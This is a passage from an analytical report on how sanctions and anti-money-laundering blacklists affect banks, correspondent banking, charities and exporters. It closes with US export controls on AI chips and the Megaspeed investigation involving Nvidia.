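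Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubt that listing has any general effect on capital flows. They reexamined Morse's analysis of cross-border bank liabilities, which showed a fall of about 14% after listing. That would be larger than the median fall in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The analysis covered only 10 of the 47 listed countries because the others lacked data on inflation, debt or other control variables. When Case-Ruchala and Nance removed the controls, they could include all 47, and the estimated fall shrank to about 2% and was no longer statistically significant. Removing the controls had made little difference in the smaller sample, so the extra countries probably explain the change.

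They also found no significant fall in foreign direct investment, portfolio inflows or World Bank aid. Their explanation is that banks follow dozens of lists, which often conflict, and buy risk profiles of individual clients from data companies. A country's place on a FATF list is crude information compared with such a profile.

The results differ partly because the studies use different periods, lists and measures of capital. All of them are also limited by the fact that FATF does not list countries at random. A country with weak banks and a corrupt government is more likely to be listed, and investors may already be leaving it. The IMF figure is therefore a poor guide to what any particular country will lose. The threat of listing can still work even if the average loss is small, because a finance minister who has read about a loss of 7.6% of GDP will probably act before the country is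 listed.

The effect may also change as national laws do. Until June 2026, British firms had to apply enhanced due diligence to both grey-listed and black-listed countries. This is now automatic only for black-listed countries, although firms must still look more closely at any customer who seems high-risk for another reason.

### How American settlements crossed borders

The United States could impose its rules on foreign banks without relying on foreign governments. Verdier points out that the largest banks suit sanctions enforcement because they are within reach of American law and can run the necessary procedures themselves. Even a bank with few American customers needs access to dollars, and the United States used that need in a series of settlements to extend its rules well beyond American territory.

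The first large cases concerned payment stripping, the removal of sanctioned names from payment messages. From the mid-1990s, staff at the British bank Lloyds TSB deleted the names of Iranian and Sudanese clients and banks, so the screening software at the correspondent bank in New York had nothing to match. Lloyds agreed to forfeit $350 million in January 2009.

Other banks used cover payments, which split the instructions in two. The sending bank told the recipient's bank directly who was paying whom, and sent the New York bank a separate message that only asked it to move money from one bank to another. This was a normal way to make payments, and the standard format for the second message had no place for the customers' names. In November 2009 Swift, the network that carries most such messages, introduced a format that included them. Credit Suisse agreed to pay $536 million that December,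 and ING $619 million in 2012.

The HSBC case of December 2012 had the widest consequences. The bank agreed to pay about $1.9 billion, partly for sanctions violations and partly because weak controls had let Mexican and Colombian drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. American prosecutors filed charges but agreed to drop them after five years if HSBC kept its promises, which included screening against OFAC's lists worldwide. An independent monitor checked its progress. HSBC had little bargaining power because it could have lost its American licence if convicted.

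Under such a promise, an HSBC branch in Asia has to check a local-currency payment between two local companies against a list that may have no legal force there, even though no legislature in the region voted for this requirement. The promise also affects banks that never signed it, because a small bank with an account at a global one usually has to satisfy the larger bank's compliance department to keep the account.

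HSBC later helped prosecutors build a case against Huawei, the most prominent company on the Entity List. In 2013 Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, assured the bank that Huawei's dealings in Iran through a company called Skycom complied with sanctions. Reuters reported in 2019 that HSBC had later investigated Huawei's accounts while the bank was under the monitor, and that its findings helped prosecutors charge Meng and Huawei with deceiving the bank. BIS cited the indictment when it added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Meng acknowledged that some of what she had told HSBC was untrue. HSBC had acted as what Kraakman called a whistleblower, and the threat of prosecution gave it a strong reason to do so.

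### What the system has achieved

FATF's ratings show that countries have found it much easier to pass laws than to make them work. Its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted the 40 recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 countries assessed received only low or moderate ratings for how well banks and other private firms carried out the preventive duties on which blacklists depend.

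Britain in 2018 and the United States in 2016 received the highest rating for proliferation sanctions, while China in 2019 received the lowest. But the same American evaluation gave the country the lowest mark for preventing the misuse of companies. Someone who buys controlled goods for North Korea through a Delaware company can benefit from that weakness despite the high rating for sanctions. The proliferation rating also covers only UN sanctions, so a country could score well while its distributors sold chips to companies on the Entity List.

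Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter made a more fundamental criticism of the evaluations in *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014), a study of how FATF and the IMF assessed countries. They found that neither body had seriously tried to measure the system's costs and benefits. Assessors could report how many suspicious transactions banks had flagged or how many people had gone to prison, but neither number shows whether there is less money laundering, because nobody knows how much there was to begin with. FATF had adopted its effectiveness ratings in 2013, partly in response to such complaints, but they still depend largely on expert judgement about the same kinds of evidence.

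In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that the system reduces criminals' finances by less than 0.1%, and that firms spend more than 100 times as much on compliance as governments recover from criminals. A recent conference of practitioners reached a milder version of the same view. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), published by GCFFC, a coalition of banks, public authorities and campaigners, puts compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and reports that confiscations are small and that nobody measures the preventive effect.

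Pol's estimate is a ratio based on rough guesses of criminal income and compliance costs. It also counts only recovered money, so it misses cases where the system makes crime harder without recovering anything, such as when a trafficker gives up on using a bank and has to carry cash. This objection is stronger for blacklists, because their main purpose is to prevent purchases, and a refused chip order leads to no confiscation. But defenders of the system are asking for a great deal of spending without a reliable figure for the crimes it prevents.

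Előd Takáts, then an economist at the IMF, showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) how the system can fail because banks report too much. In his model, a bank has to report suspicious transactions to an agency and pays a fine if it fails to report a criminal one. The bank knows which transactions look worst, but the agency sees only the reports. Higher fines make the bank report more, and beyond some point the extra reports make the useful ones harder to find.

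An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A bank handles 10,000 transactions. About 9,900 look ordinary, and one in 1,000 of these is criminal. The other 100 look suspicious, and one in five is criminal. A report costs the bank $50, so it reports a transaction if

q × F > $50,

where q is the chance that the transaction is criminal and F is the expected fine for not reporting a criminal one.

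If F is $10,000, an ordinary transaction carries an expected fine of $10 and a suspicious one $2,000. The bank reports only the 100 suspicious transactions, 20 of which are criminal. If F rises to $100,000, the expected fine for an ordinary transaction is $100, so the bank reports all 10,000 transactions, about 30 of which are criminal. An agency that has the staff to investigate only 100 reports and can't tell them apart would find 20 criminal transactions under the lower fine and on average 0.3 under the higher one.

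Takáts suggested lower fines, or a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would raise the cost of a report to $150, and the bank would again report only the suspicious transactions. He argued that the model fitted the American experience, because fines and reports had both risen there while money-laundering prosecutions had fallen.

The usual reply is that agencies search reports by name, often years later, rather than reading them in random order, so a report about a routine payment may become valuable once its sender is under investigation. Better software also lets agencies sort reports in a way that the model rules out. These points weaken the conclusion only if the reports contain accurate details, and a bank that files thousands to protect itself has little reason to write them carefully.

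### Why banks ignored permission to do less

High fines cannot fully explain excessive caution, because some banks have kept strict controls even after regulators allowed looser ones. De Koker and Casanovas describe a 2011 study of such banks in South Africa. The law allowed simpler identity checks for a basic account aimed at people on low incomes, but several banks kept the stricter ones. The researchers interviewed compliance officers and discussed the results at two workshops with officials and people from the industry.

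They found 14 reasons, some of which match Verdier's causes of overcompliance with sanctions. When a rule was unclear, officers designed procedures to satisfy every plausible reading of it. They expected South Africa to tighten its law to meet FATF's standards, and did not want to pay for a simpler system that they would soon have to replace. They also feared penalties for the bank and damage to their own careers.

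Banks also had reasons for being strict that had little to do with legal risk. One strict procedure for everyone was easier to manage, and a bank's computer system might need years of expensive changes before it could handle two kinds of customer. Where the law let staff use their judgement, senior managers often imposed a fixed rule because they did not trust employees at the counter to judge correctly. Some banks copied British practice or followed a foreign parent company. Longer forms could also help banks sell other products by giving them more information about their customers.

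Relations with the supervisor also mattered. Some officers thought it would not forgive mistakes. Others hoped that a cautious record would earn them informal advice and gentler treatment if something went wrong.

The study was small, covered one country and one type of account, and did not measure which reasons mattered most. It is useful mainly because it shows that a strict procedure can outlast the legal reason for it. A chip distributor that has programmed its system to reject every customer with a listed minority shareholder may keep doing so for the same reasons.

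FATF has since tried to make it harder for banks to use its standards as an excuse to refuse people. In February 2025, it revised Recommendation 1 to require proportionate measures (FATF 2025). Countries previously only had to permit simpler checks where risks are lower, but now they must encourage them. FATF issued new guidance on financial inclusion later that year, as FinDev Gateway's *FATF Updates Guidance on Financial Inclusion and AML Measures* (2025) reports. In June 2026, it added the UN's humanitarian exemption to Recommendation 6, so that freezes on terrorist assets should not block aid.

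The British presidency of FATF, which began in July 2026, has made risk-based supervision one of its priorities. That may matter more than the new wording. South African banks already had permission to simplify their checks in 2011, but they still had outdated computer systems and weren't convinced that a supervisor would forgive an honest mistake. Examiners could ease that worry by criticising banks for needless checks as readily as for missing ones, but the banks would still have to pay for new systems themselves.

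## What banks do to customers they find risky

Banks rarely publish which accounts they close or why, so de-risking is hard to measure. Sanctions also tend to come with wars and recessions, when banks would lend less anyway. The best studies therefore compare banks in different places that deal with the same country, or similar firms, only some of which lost banking services.

### German banks at home and abroad

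*Freeze! Financial Sanctions and Bank Responses* (Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch, 2018) examines how German banks responded to 11 sets of EU and UN financial sanctions between 2002 and 2015. It uses monthly reports that the banks must file with their central bank, showing how much each bank holds in each foreign country. Branches and subsidiaries abroad report separately from their parents.

For each bank, it compared the change in assets in a country after sanctions began with the change in other countries. The estimate for banks in Germany was −0.480 in logarithms, which converts to

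exp(−0.480) − 1 ≈ −0.38,

or a fall of 38%. In the published version, Efing, Goldbach and Nitsch (2023) put it at about 37%.

Borrowers in a country at war may want fewer loans, so this figure alone does not show that the banks were refusing business. But the German banks' foreign affiliates did not significantly change their holdings in the same countries. The gap between home and foreign offices stayed about the same after controlling for everything that happened in the borrowers' country in a given month. Lower demand should have reduced lending by both home and foreign offices, so the gap probably came from the banks' own decisions.

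Location had the largest effect where financial standards were weaker. In the 2018 version, banks in FATF member countries reduced their holdings in sanctioned countries by 27%, while affiliates elsewhere increased theirs by 66%, a rise of about 128% relative to the banks in member countries. The Conversation's *Financial sanctions*, a summary of the published research, gives a smaller relative rise of 95%, and 151% for affiliates in countries that FATF had blacklisted.

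A bank's lending can rise relative to another's even as it falls. If one bank cuts its loans from €100 million to €50 million and another cuts them from €100 million to €97.5 million, the second bank's loans end up 95% higher than the first's. The summary reports an absolute increase only for some affiliates. At the end of 2015, affiliates outside FATF held just 2.6% of the assets that all the German banks' foreign affiliates owned in sanctioned countries. The estimate for blacklisted locations in the 2018 version is based on nine countries.

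The refusal formula helps explain the pattern, because the cost of checking a loan and the risk of punishment for making it can both vary by location. German compliance staff are expensive, and strict data protection law makes their work harder. The applicable law may also differ, since EU sanctions bind companies formed in the EU and their branches abroad, but a subsidiary formed elsewhere mainly follows local law. Efing and colleagues found that affiliates outside both the EU and FATF supplied more credit when only the EU imposed sanctions, but found no clear difference between locations when the UN did. Besedes, Goldbach and Nitsch (2016) found a similar pattern in payments and investments between Germany and sanctioned countries. These flows fell immediately in both directions, with signs of partial evasion when the EU acted alone.

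The German data do not identify individual borrowers, so they cannot be used to separate compliance from overcompliance. Suppose a bank cuts €38 million from a €100 million portfolio. If listed parties owed all €38 million, the bank has only obeyed the law, but if they owed €3 million of it, the other €35 million is overcompliance. Some overcompliance is likely because most of these sanctions named a limited number of parties, but a few large state companies can account for much of a country's borrowing.

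The data also don't show whether the increased lending by affiliates abroad went to listed or unlisted borrowers. Efing and colleagues suggest that banks may have moved lawful business to places with less paperwork. From 2009 onwards, parent banks also tended to send more money to affiliates that had started doing business in sanctioned countries. Loans to unlisted borrowers would have partly offset the parents' overcompliance, while any loans to listed borrowers would have weakened the sanctions.

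### The decline of correspondent banking

Few banks have branches in every country, so they hold accounts for one another. A correspondent bank uses such an account to make payments for a bank abroad, called the respondent. If the correspondent closes the account, all of the respondent's customers lose that payment route, including those nobody considers risky.

The main data come from the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI), a body of central banks that uses records from the Swift network. It counts "active correspondents", the banks that sent or received at least one payment message between a given pair of countries, and counts a bank once for each pair. *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (Rice and von Peter, 2020) reports that the number fell by 20% between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. The number of country pairs with a direct link,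 counting each direction separately, fell from 10,800 to 9,800.

The decline continued until at least 2022, according to CPMI (2023):

| Region | Change in active correspondents, 2011–22 | Change for dollar payments |
|---|---:|---:|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | −47% | −50% |
| Oceania | −38% | −55% |
| Africa | −34% | −41% |
| Eastern Europe | −34% | −46% |
| Rest of Europe | −34% | −41% |
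| Asia | −30% | −39% |
| Northern America | −19% | −19% |

Correspondent relationships in dollars fell faster than the total almost everywhere, as one would expect if banks feared American penalties. But risk cannot be the whole explanation, because Northern Europe lost 36% of its correspondents abroad while West Africa lost 22%. The number of foreign banks per local bank fell by 51% for Cuba and 48% for Finland. The count falls equally when a Finnish bank closes redundant accounts and when a global bank stops serving Cuba, although the Finnish closure may not inconvenience anyone.

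The CPMI had promised to publish the data annually only until 2023. In his October 2025 speech *Cross-border payments*, Smets of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, still relied on the figures for 2011 to 2022. Those figures end within the first year of the financial sanctions that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Sanctions, money-laundering rules or low profit

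Rice and von Peter tested which countries lost the largest share of their correspondent banks between 2012 and 2018. Countries that FATF repeatedly named as high-risk lost about 20 percentage points more than others, and offshore financial centres lost 11 points more. Short periods on FATF's list of monitored countries had little or no effect. Countries with more corruption also lost more correspondents, while economic and trade growth helped countries keep them.

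The analysis did not find the expected link between US sanctions and the loss of correspondent banks. Some countries long under sanctions, such as South Sudan, even gained correspondents. Syria, Yemen and North Korea lost many, but FATF had also named them as high-risk and their economies were shrinking. The analysis measured sanctions by the number of years a country spent on a US list, so it treated a near-total embargo the same as a freeze on a few officials' assets. It therefore does not show that sanctions are harmless to banking relationships, but it is evidence that they did not cause most of the worldwide decline.

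Correspondent banks give mixed reasons for ending relationships. In a survey by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, about 40% cited a change in business strategy. About a third said relationships were no longer profitable, because of due diligence or for other economic reasons, and about 22% cited compliance or reputation.

These categories overlap. If a relationship brings in $30,000 a year for a correspondent bank but costs $10,000 to run and $25,000 to check, the bank loses $5,000 a year. It can truthfully say it left because of low profit, but without the checks it would have made a profit of $20,000 and stayed.

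*Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 91 banks in Eastern Europe, Central Asia, North Africa and nearby countries about the main reasons for the decline in their correspondent banking relationships. 37% said the business did not justify the cost of extra due diligence, and 32% pointed to stricter enforcement of money-laundering and terrorist-financing rules. Only 3% thought weaker demand from their own customers was important. These answers are second-hand. A correspondent may not give its real reason for leaving, and the bank it left may prefer to blame regulation rather than its own poor controls.

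Sanctions may influence banks' withdrawal even when money-laundering rules seem to explain it clearly. Borchert and colleagues say BNP Paribas's $8.9 billion penalty in 2014 accelerated the withdrawal. The bank had set aside only $1.1 billion, so its rivals had reason to expect much larger fines than before. The case was about sanctions, but other banks took it as a warning about financial crime enforcement in general and cut relationships with countries that were not under sanctions.

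The German study is the only one of these that can isolate the effect of sanctions reasonably well, because it uses the dates when they began and compares several offices' dealings with the same country. It cannot show whether the banks feared a fine, disliked the paperwork or worried about their reputation. Surveys cover those motives but depend on respondents answering truthfully.

### What happened to exporters

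An exporter usually needs a correspondent bank to get paid, and sometimes a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay once the goods have shipped. Borchert and colleagues studied what happened to exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey when local banks lost correspondents.

They matched each affected exporter with a similar one in the same country and industry. In their main comparison, they counted a firm as affected if any bank branch in its town had lost a correspondent. Four years later, affected firms were 35 percentage points less likely to export than similar firms, and their workforces were about 12% smaller.

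In a later version, Borchert and De Haas linked each firm to its own main bank. According to their summary, reprinted in IPP Media's *The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (2024), affected firms became 5 percentage points less likely to export in the short term and 20 points less likely after four years. By then their export revenue was 57% lower than that of similar firms. Small and young firms suffered most, as did customers of banks that started with few correspondents.

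Some exporters sold more at home, but not enough to make up for the loss. The final version of *Broken Relationships*, by Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues, reports that others closed. The summary also covers 17 emerging European markets. Export growth was 8 percentage points lower, and import growth 24 points lower, in countries that lost many correspondent banks than in those that lost few or none.

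This is the best evidence that de-risking harms businesses that have done nothing wrong, but the size of the harm is uncertain. The 2023 version used answers from only 23 banks in the four countries, so a few large banks could strongly influence the results. One of its two statistical methods also showed small differences between affected and unaffected firms before any bank lost a correspondent. The study cannot show how many of the abandoned banks had weak controls, but a bank's honest customers suffered even if the correspondent had good reason to distrust the bank.

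Borchert, de Haas and colleagues (2021), in *How the withdrawal of global correspondent banks hurts Emerging Europe*, found that local banks had particular trouble reaching the US financial system and replaced only some of the correspondent banks they lost, partly with Russian and Austrian banks. Relying on Russian banks proved risky. GTR's *The new iron curtain* reports that some banks in Central Asia and the Caucasus used to get their dollars through a Russian bank and lost that access after the invasion of Ukraine. Even so, Central Asia's count of active correspondents rose by 14% in 2022, according to the CPMI. Some banks there evidently found new partners, but the count does not show whether the new accounts offered the same services or cost more.

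### Charities and money-transfer firms

Banks find charities and money-transfer firms unattractive customers because they often send small sums to dangerous places. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, an American association, about two thirds of US charities working abroad reported problems with their banks. Delayed transfers were the most common problem, and only about 6% of the charities had lost an account. But in a 2015 World Bank survey of money-transfer firms, more than a quarter of the firms that answered, and almost half of their local agents, said they could no longer get banking services.

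For *Time to act*, Moret (2021) interviewed more than 30 specialists in sanctions, banking, regulation and humanitarian work, and reviewed over 40 projects on de-risking. She found refusals among insurers, shippers, couriers and suppliers of food and medicine, as well as banks. Some aid organisations had also reduced or ended their work in high-risk places for fear of breaking the rules. Bank records would not show that kind of overcompliance, because the organisations never request the payments.

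Surveys and interviews are good at finding such problems but cannot show how much of the trouble comes from sanctions. A charity whose payment to Syria is late may not know which bank in the chain delayed it. The bank may have been overcautious, or it may have been reviewing a genuine match with a listed name or waiting for a document the charity forgot to send. Organisations with bad experiences are also more likely to answer a survey, and those that closed because they had no bank cannot answer.

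A better test would compare charities with businesses of similar size that send similar sums to the same countries. If banks delayed both groups' transfers equally, the destination would be the likely cause, and if they delayed the charities' transfers more, the type of customer would matter too. Banks have the records for this comparison but little reason to publish them.

The effect on migrants who send money home is uncertain. Rice and von Peter found that payments cost more in countries with fewer correspondent banks, but saw little evidence that costs were rising. They cite World Bank case studies of eight emerging economies, where local banks and transfer firms mostly coped with having fewer correspondent relationships, which were often more expensive. Smets said that sending $200 abroad cost an average of $13, or 6.5%, at the beginning of 2025. Currency conversion and other fees account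 for part of that, and each bank along the way runs its own compliance checks.

### After sanctions end

Most large banks stayed out of Iran after the sanctions relief of January 2016, even after John Kerry appealed to them that May. This suggests that the law was not their only reason for refusing customers there. Most Iranian banks were able to rejoin Swift within weeks of the relief, and some smaller European banks with little American business began to handle Iranian payments.

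Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer and a former head of sanctions policy at the US Treasury, said in the *Wall Street Journal* that the bank had no intention of doing new business involving Iran. He objected that Washington was asking European banks to do what it still prohibited American banks from doing, and he also pointed to the risk of financial crime in Iran. Both concerns were about current conditions, so the case does not clearly show a bank remaining afraid after the reason for its fear has gone. The ban on American banks also made dollar payments nearly impossible.

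After the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, the United States authorised most business with Syria in May 2025 and ended its main Syria sanctions programme on 30 June. The EU also lifted its economic sanctions in May. In June, Syria's central bank governor announced the first direct international transfer through Swift since the early years of the civil war, from a Syrian bank to an Italian one.

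A single transfer doesn't show how many ordinary customers can use the route. According to the CPMI, the number of foreign banks receiving payments from Syria per local bank had fallen by 67% by 2022. Replacing those relationships requires each foreign bank to examine a Syrian bank's owners, customers and controls, probably for little revenue at first. Syria was also still on FATF's grey list and the US list of state sponsors of terrorism when the sanctions ended.

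Another American law, the Caesar Act, threatened foreign firms with sanctions for significant dealings with the Syrian government. The administration suspended it through 180-day waivers until Congress repealed it in December 2025. A payment takes a few days, well within one waiver, but a five-year loan would have depended on about ten in a row. Banks could therefore restore payments well before they were willing to lend.

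### What the remedies can change

Humanitarian exemptions address the legal risk of processing aid payments. UN Security Council Resolution 2664, adopted in December 2022, exempts humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in UN sanctions. For example, a bank can process an aid group's payment of a port fee to a listed official without breaking the freeze. The resolution covers UN agencies, certain aid groups and their partners, so a company that sells medicine for profit may not qualify. It applies only to UN sanctions, so governments have to write their own exemptions for national lists, as OFAC did with its general licences in December 2022.

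Before UN Security Council Resolution 2664 was adopted, Moret concluded that exemptions and licences were not usually enough to secure access to healthcare and essential goods. Many of the exemptions she reviewed were narrower than the resolution's or required an application, so her finding does not show whether the resolution works. But an exemption can help only if there is a bank to carry the payment, and Afghanistan had about 66% fewer active correspondent banks in 2022 than in 2011.

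In a comfort letter, an authority assures a bank that it will not be punished for a particular transaction. In January 2020, the US Treasury gave one for a trial payment under a Swiss arrangement for humanitarian trade with Iran, and medicines worth about €2.3 million reached Iranian patients. The trial showed that a written promise from the enforcing authority can persuade a bank to act. However, it also required detailed information about the transaction, and an assurance for one shipment does not cover later ones.

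Neither remedy makes an unprofitable customer profitable. The US Treasury's de-risking strategy of April 2023 named profitability as the primary factor in banks' decisions, which agrees with the surveys of correspondents. It recommended more consistent supervision, clearer guidance and closer study of why banks close accounts. These measures could reduce the cost of checking a customer if examiners accept simpler checks in practice, but under the strategy banks were neither paid nor required to serve customers.

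In August 2025, President Trump signed an order on fair banking that directs federal regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason to criticise banks, and to look for banks that dropped customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business. The order may help an American firm that its bank found embarrassing, but it does little for a charity whose payments to Syria cost the bank more to check than they earn it, because it does not relax sanctions or the penalties for breaking them. In the Financial Stability Board's survey, reputation and compliance together accounted for fewer closures than business strategy did.

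Sharing checks among banks might directly reduce their cost. Smets describes Project Mandala, a BIS experiment in which the sender's bank runs all the required checks and attaches a proof that the other banks can verify. The project has tested this for sanctions screening and rules on capital flows. If four banks each spend $50 checking a payment, the total is $200. If one bank spends $50 on the check and the other three spend $5 each to verify the proof, the total is $65. The saving depends on how the law treats the banks that rely on the proof. If they remain strictly liable for a listed party that the first bank missed, they may repeat the check anyway.

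## Chip makers and distributors

A single order of AI chips can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so a chip seller is less likely than a bank to turn a customer away and more likely to ask too few questions. Most of the evidence on chip companies comes from investigations, which cannot show how often checks fail.

### From the chip maker to the data centre

Nvidia designs its AI chips, and a contract manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, makes the silicon. Nvidia then sells the chips, often mounted eight to a board, to server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. A large cloud company may buy straight from the server builder. Smaller customers tend to go through a distributor, which holds stock and gives credit, or a reseller, which adds installation and support. The owner may keep the servers in a rented building and may rent out their computing power.

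| Seller | Usual direct customer | What it normally knows about the end user |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Server builder | The end user of large projects it helps to plan, or of chips that need support |
| Server builder | Cloud company, distributor or reseller | The delivery address and the type of server |
| Distributor | Reseller | What the reseller declares |
| Reseller | Data-centre company | The buyer's staff, site and payments |
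| Data-centre company | Tenants | Account names, payments and usage |

The chip maker has the most power in this chain but often the least direct knowledge of where its chips end up. When chips are scarce, it can cut off a server builder that sells to buyers it shouldn't. It can also require reports on where its products go. Chip makers have long collected sales reports from distributors because the discounts they give often depend on who the final customer is.

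### What a seller has to ask

The export regulations include a BIS guide to knowing your customer. Its red flags include a buyer who will not say what a product is for, orders something that does not suit its business, declines the usual installation and training, or gives a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. A seller that notices a red flag must resolve it before shipping. If it cannot, it should hold the goods or apply for a licence. A seller that sees no red flag has no general duty to check what the customer says, but BIS tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by discouraging customers from explaining what they plan to do.

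BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which formally tells it that it needs a licence to ship to a specific customer (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). BIS has used such letters for whole countries too. In August 2022, one stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China without a licence, weeks before a general rule did the same. A letter takes effect much faster than a rule, but it binds only the company that receives it. BIS does not normally publish these letters, so a competitor may keep supplying the same customer without knowing about the risk.

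In January 2025, BIS imposed stricter duties on chip manufacturers. Analysts had found silicon made by TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, which TSMC was not allowed to supply. TSMC had made the parts for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. Under the new rule, a manufacturer must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. It can overcome the presumption if, for example, the designer is on an approved list or a trusted packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion). Manufacturers must also vet some designers and report to BIS on their orders.

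A manufacturer that knows little about a chip must presume it is restricted, which gives it a reason to find out more. Distributors usually have the opposite incentive, because one that knows little about a customer may be free to sell. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security removed some of the ways for designers in higher-risk countries to overcome this presumption about their chips.

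In May 2025, BIS published guidance on the diversion of AI chips, which added red flags but no new licence requirement. BIS warns sellers about customers that bought no such chips before October 2022, when the main controls on China began, and about data centres that cannot show they have enough power and cooling. Firm A's 1,000 servers would need roughly 10 megawatts before cooling, so the distributor could ask for the site's electricity contract. BIS also recommends checking a customer's ownership and getting a written statement of how it will use the chips.

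Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed licence applications for some chip sales to China, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. The seller has to show that the Chinese buyer has adequate security and screens its own customers, which means that a Chinese company helps enforce American rules. An independent laboratory in the United States also has to test the chips before export.

Some Chinese buyers helped edit such conditions. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, received draft conditions for H200 sales from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Teter shared them with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, combined their edits and presented their position to American officials. He also testified that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to sell through two intermediaries.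 When lawmakers raised reports that the intermediaries might be fronts for smuggling, he questioned whether diversion inside China mattered.

The November 2026 rule requires chip exporters, manufacturers and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. For sales covered by the rule, they can no longer rely solely on what customers say about themselves.

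### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, split off from 7Road, a Chinese games company, in 2023. It has since reportedly acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware, including more than 136,000 graphics processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner.

At the time, a company could generally buy chips in Singapore without a licence unless its headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, so Megaspeed's ownership mattered. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, used corporate records to trace links between Megaspeed and past investment by the Chinese state. That investment is a good reason to ask whether Megaspeed had a Chinese parent when it bought the chips, but it does not prove that it did.

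The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. A spokesperson later stressed that the decision was voluntary, because Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and Nvidia had not received an "is informed" letter about the company.

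Teter has given a different date for the block, testifying that he ordered it in October 2025, according to the House committee's summary. The reasons given also differ. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive (who is not related to Alice Huang), testified that Megaspeed had stopped Nvidia from inspecting some of its boxes. Teter reportedly told a White House official in 2026 that Nvidia had ended the relationship because of bad publicity about Alice Huang.

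Whichever date is right, Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia chips. It imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, according to a Bloomberg investigation of Malaysian trade records relayed in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Those chips may have come through a server builder. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) carries a Reuters report on Megaspeed's internal records from 2024 and 2025. In July 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded an order for 249 GB300 "computing modules" for $804 million. The seller was Aivres Systems, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. (As an American company, Aivres would have been outside the suspended Affiliates Rule.)

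If each module was a standard rack of 72 chips, the order was for

249 × 72 = 17,928 chips,

at just under $44,900 each. The chips imported in November cost almost exactly the same. This suggests that the imports were most of the July order, although Reuters could not establish which orders in the records Aivres or other suppliers had filled. If so, Megaspeed placed the order after Nvidia's stated block and received the chips after both possible dates.

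The $13.3 billion total in the Reuters report is much less informative because it includes deposits, loans, amended contracts and overlapping transactions. Many of the largest entries are for computing power that Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, planned to rent from Megaspeed.

Nvidia defended Megaspeed during the investigation. In late summer 2025, Teter called Kessler to ask whether BIS had played a role in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. In mid-November, Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in the right place, and that the government had told it there was no need to cut Megaspeed off. In December, it said it had checked more warehouses that held the missing hardware, but didn't say how many chips it had found. Bloomberg later found that Nvidia had given US officials a count of its partners' chip sales to Megaspeed that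 was 50,000 too low. Nvidia also told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a further allegation from the *New York Times* that Nvidia's intervention stalled the Commerce investigation. The two departments, in a statement they said was meant to correct inaccurate reports, explained only that the Justice Department took the lead after the June inspection. Teter testified that he asked BIS enforcement officials about the case and that they told him it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an open investigation.

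In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, had helped Chinese companies evade US export controls. Singapore police said they were also investigating the company. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that its chips had been diverted.

The listing covers six other companies, including Speedmatrix and Apex. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS did not find that any diversion had occurred. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) notes that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

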